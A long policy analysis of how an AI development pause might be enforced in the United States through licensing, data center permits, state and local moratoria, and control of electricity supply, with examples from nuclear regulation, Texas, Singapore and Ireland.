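Supporters of AI licenses often cite nuclear power, where licensing seems to have stopped an industry. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year while it rewrote its safety requirements. It did not authorize construction of another reactor until 2012, when it licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

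Reactor orders began to fall before the accident, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that regulation caused the slowdown. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only a handful a year after 1974, and none after 1978. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

Weak demand explains those decisions better. Until 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year, enough to double in a decade, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned, whether nuclear or coal.

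Cost is harder to separate from regulation. The new requirements made builders redo finished work, and the resulting delays were very expensive when interest rates rose above 15 percent. But costs were climbing before 1979, and not only because of safety rules. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may have caused some of those expenses too, because inspections and redesigns require more supervision.

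Most likely, falling demand ended the reactor boom, and regulation and rising costs then made it harder for the industry to recover. The reactor case is therefore weak evidence that licensing alone can hold back AI for decades. The NRC was restraining utilities that had mostly lost interest in building, whereas an AI agency would have to restrain companies whose customers and investors want more AI, and would face constant pressure to approve their applications.

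In the year after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held up operating licenses for reactors that had cost their owners hundreds of millions of dollars, and the owners waited. A short pause under a license system can therefore work even when a great deal of money is at stake. An AI agency would find enforcement harder than the NRC did, since nobody can hide a nuclear power station or run one without fuel that the government tracks. The NRC also let most of the construction it had already approved continue, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. An AI pause that stopped only new licenses would likewise let approved training runs continue, although a training run lasts months and a reactor takes many years to build.

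Nuclear reactors once needed one permit for construction and another for operation. A utility could spend billions on a plant before it knew whether it could run it, which was one reason the NRC later created a combined license. Separate licenses for training and release would put AI developers in the same position. Investors would dislike the risk, but it would also make them cautious about paying for a model that might fail its tests.

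### Regulatory capture and abuse of power

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it. Le Pogam also shares Sacks's fear of regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his remarks approvingly. His first objection is a little unfair to Amodei, whose June essay asks for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, though it gives few details of how that protection would work.

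Companies can capture the agency that regulates them without conspiring, because they often employ most of the experts. The FAA, the model for Amodei's plan, had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and American authorities grounded the fleet in March 2019, after most other countries had. An AI agency would be under even more pressure to delegate, since the companies know their models best and pay far more than the government. Amodei's plan would allow authorized private evaluators, whose income might depend on the companies they test. Congress could require the agency to assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on the whole industry, so that no company could choose a lenient evaluator.

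Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, according to Common Dreams, that nobody can yet reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might continue dangerously with official approval. Better-paid or more honest inspectors wouldn't solve this problem. If Westover and Sheffield are right, an agency should refuse a license when the tests are inconclusive, and at present that might mean refusing most licenses.

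It helps to keep the regulator separate from the department that promotes the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too friendly to the companies it regulated. The split created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic has made abuse of power a more immediate concern. In that dispute, the government could only take away contracts. If it also controlled training licenses, it could shut down the company's main line of work or quietly approve a rival's application a few weeks sooner. The Sanders–Casar department would be particularly vulnerable to such abuse because the president can fire a cabinet secretary at will. A commission with members from both parties and fixed terms would offer more protection, but the Supreme Court has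 weakened such arrangements in recent years.

Limiting what officials may consider would also help. Amodei's June proposal would let them block a model only for the four risks he names, so an official could not refuse a license because a chatbot had embarrassed the president. Congress could also require written reasons, short deadlines and a fast appeal to judges with access to classified evidence. These safeguards work best for a decision about a single model, and offer less protection if officials can adjust a vague standard of risk until a company they disfavor fails it.

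AI Futures Project prefers risk assessment in principle but recognizes that approving models one at a time leaves room for favoritism. A compute rule applies equally to every frontier company, and outsiders can tell fairly easily whether officials have let one of them ignore it. A uniform halt is therefore less open to favoritism, though it also stops research that might have been harmless.

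## Permits to build data centers

Companies in the United States can train a model without a license, but they need permits to build the data centers where they train. Officials at every level of government can refuse these permits, which lets them limit new capacity but not existing capacity. Most of these officials work for cities, counties and states, so they can act even while the White House opposes a pause.

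### The permits and who grants them

A developer that wanted to build a 300-megawatt data center on farmland and run it partly on its own gas turbines would need most of the approvals below. The times are approximate and vary widely by location.

| Approval | Who grants it | Usual time | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or a special-use permit | City or county | A few months to over a year | Conflict with the local plan; noise, traffic or other harm to neighbors |
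| Building permit | City or county | Weeks to months | Plans that break building, fire or electrical codes |
| Air permit for generators and turbines | State or regional air agency | Months for backup generators; about a year for a large gas plant | Emissions above legal limits, or inadequate pollution controls |
| Construction stormwater permit | State agency or the Environmental Protection Agency | Days to weeks | No adequate plan to control runoff |
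| Water rights and wastewater permits | State agency or local utility | Months | Too little water, or discharges above legal limits |
| Wetlands permit, if the site has protected wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | About two months for minor damage; often over a year otherwise | A less damaging alternative exists |
| Federal environmental review, if the project needs federal land, money or permits | The federal agency involved | Up to one year for a short review, two for a full one | None of its own, but the agency may then refuse its land, money or permit |

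Officials have the most freedom over rezoning. An elected council can refuse to rezone farmland for almost any reason related to public welfare. If the land is already zoned for data centers, the council usually has to approve a plan that follows the rules. State environmental agencies have less freedom, because they generally have to grant a permit to any applicant who meets the legal standards. The Clean Air Act also gives an agency one year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution, so a state that froze those permits indefinitely would break federal law.

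A council can delay a data center more easily than it can refuse one. It can postpone a hearing, ask for another traffic study, or pass a short moratorium while it rewrites its zoning code. Meanwhile, the developer pays interest on the land and equipment, and may decide to build somewhere else.

County and state permitting officials have far less control over training runs than over the construction of data centers. Counties regulate land use and state agencies regulate air and water, but a building that trains models makes much the same noise and needs much the same cooling as one that serves a chatbot. A county that banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP in a permit would have to show that state law lets it regulate computation, and it would have no inspectors able to check compliance. Once the building is open, officials can usually revoke a permit only if the operator breaks its terms.

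### Growth without a new building

Suppose a developer uses 10 percent of its compute for its largest training run, and its total compute has been growing 2.5 times a year. A moratorium then stops that growth completely. The developer can respond by giving its largest run 40 percent of its compute, which makes the run 4 times as large. To find how long new construction would have taken to achieve the same thing, solve

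2.5^t = 4, so t = ln 4 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.5 years.

The developer has gained a factor of 4 in compute for the run, or about 18 months of growth, without a new building. If it gave the run all its compute, it would gain a factor of 10, or two and a half years of growth, but it would have nothing left for its customers. The time gained depends on the growth rate, and for a company whose compute normally grows fivefold each year, a factor of 4 equals only about 10 months of growth.

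If most of its compute goes to capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the developer could take the extra 30 percent from there instead of cutting service. But it would then run fewer of the experiments that lead to better training methods. It could also make this shift only once, so a long moratorium would eventually slow it down.

Data centers already under construction further delay the effect of a building moratorium. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts 56.7 gigawatts under construction nationwide and considers this capacity less exposed to the new pauses, which mostly target projects that haven't started. A moratorium is therefore better suited to limiting how much training companies can do in three or four years than to stopping training next month.

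### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

The strictest proposal in Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced in March and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House in June. The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, as sites for advanced AI chips generally do.

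Under the bill, construction at these sites could not "commence or proceed", so half-finished projects would stop too. The bill would also forbid companies from upgrading existing data centers, which would probably stop them from replacing old chips with new ones. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but companies could keep training AI with the chips they already have.

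The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws meeting certain conditions and expressly terminated it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centers did not raise anyone's electricity bill and give affected communities the right to reject them. Some of these conditions are so broad that legislators could argue about them for decades, although a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fines or prison terms. To stop a company that kept building, the government would therefore probably have to seek a court order.

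A separate clause requires the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. No country has such laws, so the ban would at first apply to Britain and Japan as much as to China. The clause is harsh on allies, but without it American chipmakers could export the chips they could no longer sell at home.

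The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls this approach unilateral disarmament and says it would let other countries surpass America's leading companies. The export clause weakens that objection because foreign rivals would also lose access to American hardware. They could still use the hardware they already had and any they made themselves.

In March, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) gave the bill little chance and reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed with the Interior Secretary that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" to China. The idea had more support after the midterms. Leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium in mid-November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*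 (2026). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican senator, urged his party to act before it lost its majority. But supporters of a moratorium do not necessarily support this bill, which would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### State and local moratoria

New York has the first statewide moratorium. In June its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order in July that pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers above 50 megawatts. Projects that already have permits can go ahead, and the order exempts research, education and health care, according to Straight Arrow's *New York becomes first state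 to hit pause*. Maine's legislature also passed an 18-month moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

Developers have challenged local moratoria in court, because a county has only the powers that its state gives it. Hill County, the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, repealed it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million and argued that Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. The developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. In Chatham County, North Carolina, another developer claims vested rights, meaning that a later change in the rules can't take away a permission it has already relied on. It had spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed in writing that the site's zoning allowed the project. A third developer is challenging an emergency moratorium in Imperial County, California, arguing that public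 opposition isn't an emergency.

Texas tried a pause on a much larger scale. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott froze grid approvals for large data centers, and on September 21 he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue them no permits until the state had audited the industry. The National Law Review's *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers* (2026) lists power generation, water rights and wastewater among the permits affected. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) notes that the order covered projects the grid freeze had missed, including smaller data centers and those building their own power plants.

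Permitting and construction continued after Abbott ordered the pause. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the agency, TCEQ, said it was complying. The Houston Chronicle checked 14 projects against state records and satellite images and found that construction had progressed at at least six. *The data center pause is officially over*, an Off the Kuff blog post quoting the newspaper's review, describes a $10 billion campus in the Panhandle where work continued after officials had told the developers that their permit was suspended. The operators said they had followed the agency's orders, and some said the agency had let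 them continue.

On November 13, ten days after he lost the election, Abbott's office told the agency to start issuing permits again. The office said it did so because the grid operator had finished gathering information, though the audit itself wasn't due until December. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that Hinojosa had predicted for months that Abbott would lift the pause after the election. A governor who orders a pause by letter can also end it that way. Construction continued during the pause, which shows that a permit freeze requires site visits, even though a building is far easier to see than a training run.

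Local bans have had little effect on total capacity so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027.

### The November 2026 votes

David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a pause, writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that 40 of the 41 data center measures on local ballots went against the industry. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), by lawyers who advise developers, confirms that result with all 41 counted. Other trackers include slightly different measures. Ballotpedia counted 47 decided over the whole year, 46 of them for tighter limits, as Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota,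 where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

Many of the measures are milder than the score suggests. The most common type caps a data center's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some moratoria last only 180 days. Others are severe, such as the outright bans that voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved by more than three to one, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that a Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it.

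A cap of 25 megawatts keeps out the largest training sites, but a company could build several smaller sites in different towns and link them for a single training run, with some loss of efficiency. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays.

Krueger also cites the Texas governor's race, in which he says Hinojosa focused her campaign on a moratorium. CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026) reports that she won with 52.8 percent of the vote. But KJZZ's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa wins race for Texas governor, ousting Greg Abbott* (2026) describes a campaign focused on public education and household costs. Abbott had also paused permits by then, so voters weren't choosing between a candidate who would restrict data centers and one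 who wouldn't. Krueger's larger claim, that voters want a pause on AI itself, rests on opinion polls. The local measures can't support it because they were about data center buildings.

Thomas finds that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Those states account for 41 percent of the nation's planned capacity, or 158.6 gigawatts, of which 88.4 are in Texas. A pause would prevent less construction than these figures suggest, because developers often propose more projects than they build.

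The winners can't keep all their promises alone. A governor can usually tell state agencies to withhold permits where the law gives the agencies discretion, choose new regulators, and sign or veto bills. But a permanent ban requires legislation, and developers with vested rights could sue. In Ohio, Amy Acton wants a moratorium until data centers meet conditions such as supplying their own energy, but Republicans kept both chambers of the legislature. The group Conserve Ohio hopes to bypass the legislature with a 2027 constitutional amendment that would ban data centers above 25 megawatts, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won in Georgia, may have an easier time because her party appears to have taken the state House.

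Hinojosa's position is weaker than Abbott's was. When she takes office on January 19, 2027, she will face a Republican state Senate and an environmental commission that Abbott appointed. Its three members serve six-year terms, one of which ends every two years, and a Texas governor can't remove a predecessor's appointees. Unless a member resigns, she may have to wait until 2029 to appoint a majority. FOX 4's *Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas governor's race a historic shift* (2026) reports that at least one state legislator has also asked Abbott to call a special session to cut the governor's emergency powers before she takes office.

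### Singapore, 2019–2022

Opponents of a moratorium say that construction would move elsewhere. Singapore's moratorium is a partial test of that claim. In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centers, though projects that already had approval continued. Existing data centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity and took up scarce land. The government lifted the moratorium in 2022 but kept tight control over new capacity, awarding only about 80 megawatts to four applicants in 2023.

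Much of the construction went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Capacity there grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2024, including sites that were planned or under construction, according to the research firm DC Byte. The moratorium was only partly responsible. Most of this growth came after it had ended, when demand for AI was surging everywhere, and Johor's cheap land and power would have attracted developers anyway. But Johor's main advantage was that it could serve customers in Singapore with almost no network delay, which would have mattered much less if developers had been able to build freely in Singapore.

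Training should be even easier to relocate than the services that moved to Johor, because it doesn't have to respond to users instantly. New York's moratorium could therefore send projects to Pennsylvania without reducing the national total. A nationwide moratorium would be harder to escape, because few other countries could quickly supply as much power.

### Faster federal permits

The federal government has used its permitting powers to speed up construction. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", which covers, among other projects, data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI. The order directs agencies to find types of work they can exempt from detailed environmental review, and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost doesn't trigger a review. It also directs the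 Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to offer suitable land. The next day, the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

The order changes little for a data center on private land, because such a project may need no federal approval and the order can't make a county rezone a farm. Federal land matters more, since local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government there, and a developer could use it to avoid a county that opposes the project. State air pollution rules still apply on federal land, so a governor could hold up the permit for a gas plant there. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to streamline permitting further and to let data centers generate their own power, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*.

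A president who favored a pause could instead use federal land to help enforce it. As a landlord, the government can put conditions in a lease that a zoning board can't put in a permit, such as a requirement that the tenant stop training on request. President Biden's order of January 2025, which Trump's order revoked, took a small step in this direction by linking the use of federal sites to security evaluations of the models developed there. But a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land.

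### Hardware overhang

If a ban on training still allowed data center construction, companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers and could use all those chips for training as soon as the ban ended. Researchers call this accumulated capacity a hardware overhang. If the stock of chips grows by a factor of g each year and the ban lasts T years, the largest possible training run at the end is g^T times as large as at the start. With growth of 2.5 times a year, it would be about 6 times as large after two years and 16 times as large after three.

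A building moratorium alongside the ban would limit the stock of compute. If projects already under construction raised it to 1.5 times its initial level and no others followed, it would stay there however long the ban lasted. Some overhang would remain because chip designers would keep improving their chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a decade, and companies would install the better chips as soon as the moratorium allowed it. Krueger would go further and stop the production of chips that can train models.

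People disagree about how much the jump would matter. The danger is that developers would go through several years' growth in a few months, with little time to study the intermediate models and correct their faults, even though a pause wouldn't increase the final stock of chips. Opponents of a pause argue that this could make AI more dangerous than steady progress would. Better training methods could make the jump larger, since researchers can work on many of them during a ban without a large training run.

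Others expect a smaller effect. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for similar overhangs in other technologies and found none. One reader replied that this may be weak evidence about AI, because progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training. That is a good reply, but it assumes that chipmakers would invest as heavily during a ban. If much of the demand for their best chips comes from training, they would probably make fewer of them, and g would fall.

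The companies would also need their chips to serve customers, and engineers can't safely make a training run 16 times larger in one step, because new faults appear at each scale. A factor of 6 is also small compared with the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was about 70-fold.

The government could soften the jump by lifting the ban gradually. If it let the largest permitted run double every six months, companies would need about 16 months to use up the overhang from a two-year ban. The government would have to keep to that schedule despite lobbying from companies with idle chips and from investors who had already waited two years.

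## Control of the electricity supply

Local officials lose most of their power over a data center once it opens, but it needs electricity for as long as it runs. A government that could cut off the electricity could stop a training run already in progress, which no zoning board can do. American utilities and grid operators already disconnect large users during shortages, but no law requires them to disconnect a data center because its AI model is dangerous.

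### From request to connection

A developer that wants 300 megawatts first files an interconnection request with the local utility, stating how much power it needs, where and by when, and usually pays a deposit. The utility and the regional grid operator then model the grid with the new site added, looking for lines and transformers that would overload on a very hot day or after another line failed, and list the upgrades needed. If they approve the request, the developer signs an agreement on who pays for the upgrades, and the utility builds them, which can take years because large transformers are scarce.

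The developer also needs a contract for the electricity itself. In most states it buys from the local utility at a rate the state has approved. In Texas and other states with competitive markets, it can buy from a retailer or directly from a power plant.

Officials can most easily delay a data center before its grid connection is approved, by holding up the connection study. Once the site is connected, the utility has a duty to serve it. The utility can disconnect a customer that doesn't pay or endangers the network, and it can reduce supply to customers during a shortage under rules regulators have approved. It can't ordinarily disconnect a customer because of what the customer computes.

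### The electricity in one training run

Consider a site with 200,000 chips that draws 300 MW, roughly Epoch AI's figures for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis in early 2025. Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024 gives a realistic speed for each chip. Nvidia rates the H100 chips that Meta used at about 10^15 operations per second, but they achieved only about 4 × 10^14 in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's model Grok 4, would take

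5 × 10^26 / (200,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 6.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 72 days.

Its electricity use would be

300 MW × 72 days × 24 hours ≈ 520,000 MWh, or 520 GWh.

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centers used about 415,000 GWh in 2024, and they used more in 2025. The run would therefore use only about 0.1 percent of the 2025 total, but all of it at one site.

Larger sites need less time. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that by September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI equates to 618 MW. Even with chips no more efficient than Meta's, a site of that size could finish the same run in about 35 days, so a court order that took two months to obtain would come too late.

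Disconnecting the site would stop the run, though not instantly. Large data centers have batteries that last for minutes and usually diesel generators that last longer. At about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, a 300 MW site would burn about 500,000 gallons of diesel a day, enough to fill more than 50 tanker trucks. Supplying that much fuel is feasible for a few days but would be very hard to sustain for 72 days.

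The developer also wouldn't lose its work, because it regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that copy might take up 14 terabytes, and the developer could send it to another site in about 20 minutes over a fast network link. If it had enough chips there, it could then continue the run. An order to disconnect would therefore have to cover at least every site where the developer has enough chips for the run.

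Rationing everyone's electricity would work much less well. Suppose a developer has 1,500 MW of data centers and uses 300 MW for its largest training run. If the government cut everyone's supply by 20 percent, the developer would lose 300 MW, but it could keep the run at full power by cutting other work, leaving its customers with slower service or none.

Raising the price of electricity would be even less effective. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American industrial rate, the 520 GWh would cost about $42 million. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware at Colossus cost about $7 billion. If the chips last four years, using them for 72 days costs about $345 million, so doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost of chips and electricity by about 11 percent. Aluminum smelters would shut down at a much lower electricity price than a frontier developer would.

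Households could also suffer before developers do. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that millions of people lost power and heat during the Texas winter storm of 2021 while industrial operations stayed online. More than 200 people died.

Even a targeted order would need care, because sudden drops in demand can also destabilize a grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously after a power line fault, and grid operators had to act quickly to keep voltages from rising too far. A government that wanted to disconnect many sites should order them to reduce their load over several hours.

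### Who controls American electricity

| Body | What it controls | What it could do in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales | Change the terms on which the grid serves large users |
| Energy Department | Emergency orders in energy shortages; loans | Redirect electricity for a short time, if there is a shortage |
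| State utility commissions | Retail service and rates | Change when a utility may refuse or curtail a data center, as far as state law allows |
| Grid operators | Grid studies and the balance of supply and demand | Cut a site's power within minutes to protect the grid |

Texas's main grid lies almost entirely inside the state, so FERC has little authority over it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid, and the state's Public Utility Commission oversees ERCOT.

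In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting users above 20 MW to the interstate grid, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). States typically oversee such connections, Mint reported in *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm*. Wright wanted to connect data centers faster.

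On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose better ones, instead of issuing a national rule. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that the order stopped short of what the administration wanted. Analysts told Bloomberg Law that the order protected FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission on behalf of large users, but declined to settle who controls other parts of the process (Mondaq, *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*, 2026).

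All six operators have filed proposals (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*, 2026). In early December, some comment periods were still open, and PJM, which serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., wanted several of its changes to take effect in March 2027. FERC has kept the original proceeding open and could still adopt a national rule (McGuireWoods, 2026).

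A future FERC that wanted to enforce a pause would find this authority hard to use. The Federal Power Act requires just and reasonable terms and forbids undue discrimination between customers. A rule that denied transmission to sites that train AI but not to other sites of the same size would invite a discrimination challenge. FERC has already rejected a milder distinction, PJM's proposal to curtail large users that did not bring matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

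### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

The Energy Secretary can act much faster than FERC. Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary can order "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as he thinks will best meet an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or a shortage of generating or transmission equipment.

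Wright used this power on data centers several times in 2026. During a heat wave in May, PJM asked for help because it expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the afternoon peak. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) allowed PJM to make data centers and other large users run their backup generators as a last resort before blackouts. The order lasted three days and exempted generators at hospitals, military sites, water plants and similar facilities. A similar order covered Texas for a winter storm in January, and *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports another in October.

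These orders let grid operators tell data centers to run on backup power, but none required a data center to stop computing. Even if PJM had told data centers to switch to backup power in May, a developer with enough diesel could have continued a training run. The orders show that Washington can authorize such a switch at short notice, but not whether it can make a data center stop computing.

A Secretary probably could not use section 202(c) to enforce a pause, because the danger posed by an AI model is not a shortage of electricity. Data centers are causing much of the growth in demand, so a Secretary could try to cite a real shortage as the legal reason and order utilities to supply homes first. Courts would probably accept that during a heat wave but become more skeptical as the weather cooled.

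The same Secretary has interpreted the law broadly for the opposite purpose. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) counts 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and early April 2026, compared with 20 events in the previous 25 years. Many of the recent orders forced old coal and gas plants to stay open, although the grid operators hadn't asked for that. An order that overrides environmental rules expires after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it, and renewals had kept one Michigan coal plant open for about a year. If courts allowed a shortage order against data centers at all, renewals could keep it in force for as long.

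### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further than the federal government in making data centers accept disconnection. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, after grid officials warned that demand could double in six years and bring back the risk of deadly blackouts. The law covers new users of at least 75 MW. Kern says they must prove they control their site, disclose duplicate requests for power elsewhere in Texas, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency. The disconnection rule applies only to sites that connect after 2025.

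ERCOT and the utilities need working procedures and equipment to cut off these sites, and the same equipment could enforce a pause. The law lets them use it only when the grid is short of power. The legislature could add another reason for disconnection, for example by requiring a utility to disconnect a site when an AI regulator certifies that the site is training a model without permission. The utility could act without knowing anything about AI, but the regulator would need reliable evidence of the violation, which is hard to get from electricity use alone.

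Tyler Norris of Duke University expects other regions to move in the same direction. He told O’Donovan that in a shortage "there's going to be a push to curtail the data center first" unless it serves a critical national security function. An AI developer with military contracts might claim that exception.

### The Texas freeze of August 2026

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection, and to approve no more until the audits were finished. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first combined study of large connection requests. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists what companies had to disclose, which included their owners, financing, tax incentives, and expected water and electricity use, but not what the chips would compute.

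The freeze covered data centers of every type and size in ERCOT's queue, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). It probably exempted projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region and projects that would generate all their own power without connecting to the grid. Sites already connected could keep operating.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of them from data centers, while the state's record demand is 91 gigawatts. But developers often file several requests for one project, and Thomas Gleeson, chairman of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, had said in June that much of this load would never arrive. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, reports that the audit covered 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand, still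 more than twice the record.

The legal basis was thin. Abbott acted by letter, citing some data centers' failure to answer a survey of water and power use under the state's budget law. Texas governors have little formal power to command the Public Utility Commission, but they appoint its members, and the commission and ERCOT did as he asked. They also asked legislators to "clarify" their authority to impose further reliability requirements on data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. The request suggests they were unsure how far that authority extended.

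The freeze delayed new approvals but did little to limit computing in Texas while it lasted. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate's last two buildings in Abilene came online around November 1, three months after Abbott's letter, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. By November 5, 93 percent of companies had answered ERCOT's questions, but ERCOT did not expect to deliver its audit reports until December 10. The commission planned to discuss them a week later.

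Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa plans the longer halt she campaigned on. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reports that it would affect environmental permits and grid connections. Her conditions include protecting local water and making companies pay for the electrical infrastructure they need. She has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

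That limit leaves a lot of capacity unaffected. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has 25 gigawatts of data center projects under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. A further 90 gigawatts are at an earlier stage and more exposed to a stop. The 25 gigawatts alone would supply more than 80 sites the size of the one in our calculation. The legislature meets until May 2027, so her stop could last several months if the utility commissioners, whom Abbott appointed, cooperate.

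### Dublin since 2021

A freeze on grid connections can last for years, as in Ireland. In November 2021, the country's energy regulator told the grid companies to judge new data centers by whether they were in a congested area, could generate their own power and could reduce demand when asked. Dublin was congested, and the grid operator indicated that it was unlikely to connect new data centers there before 2028.

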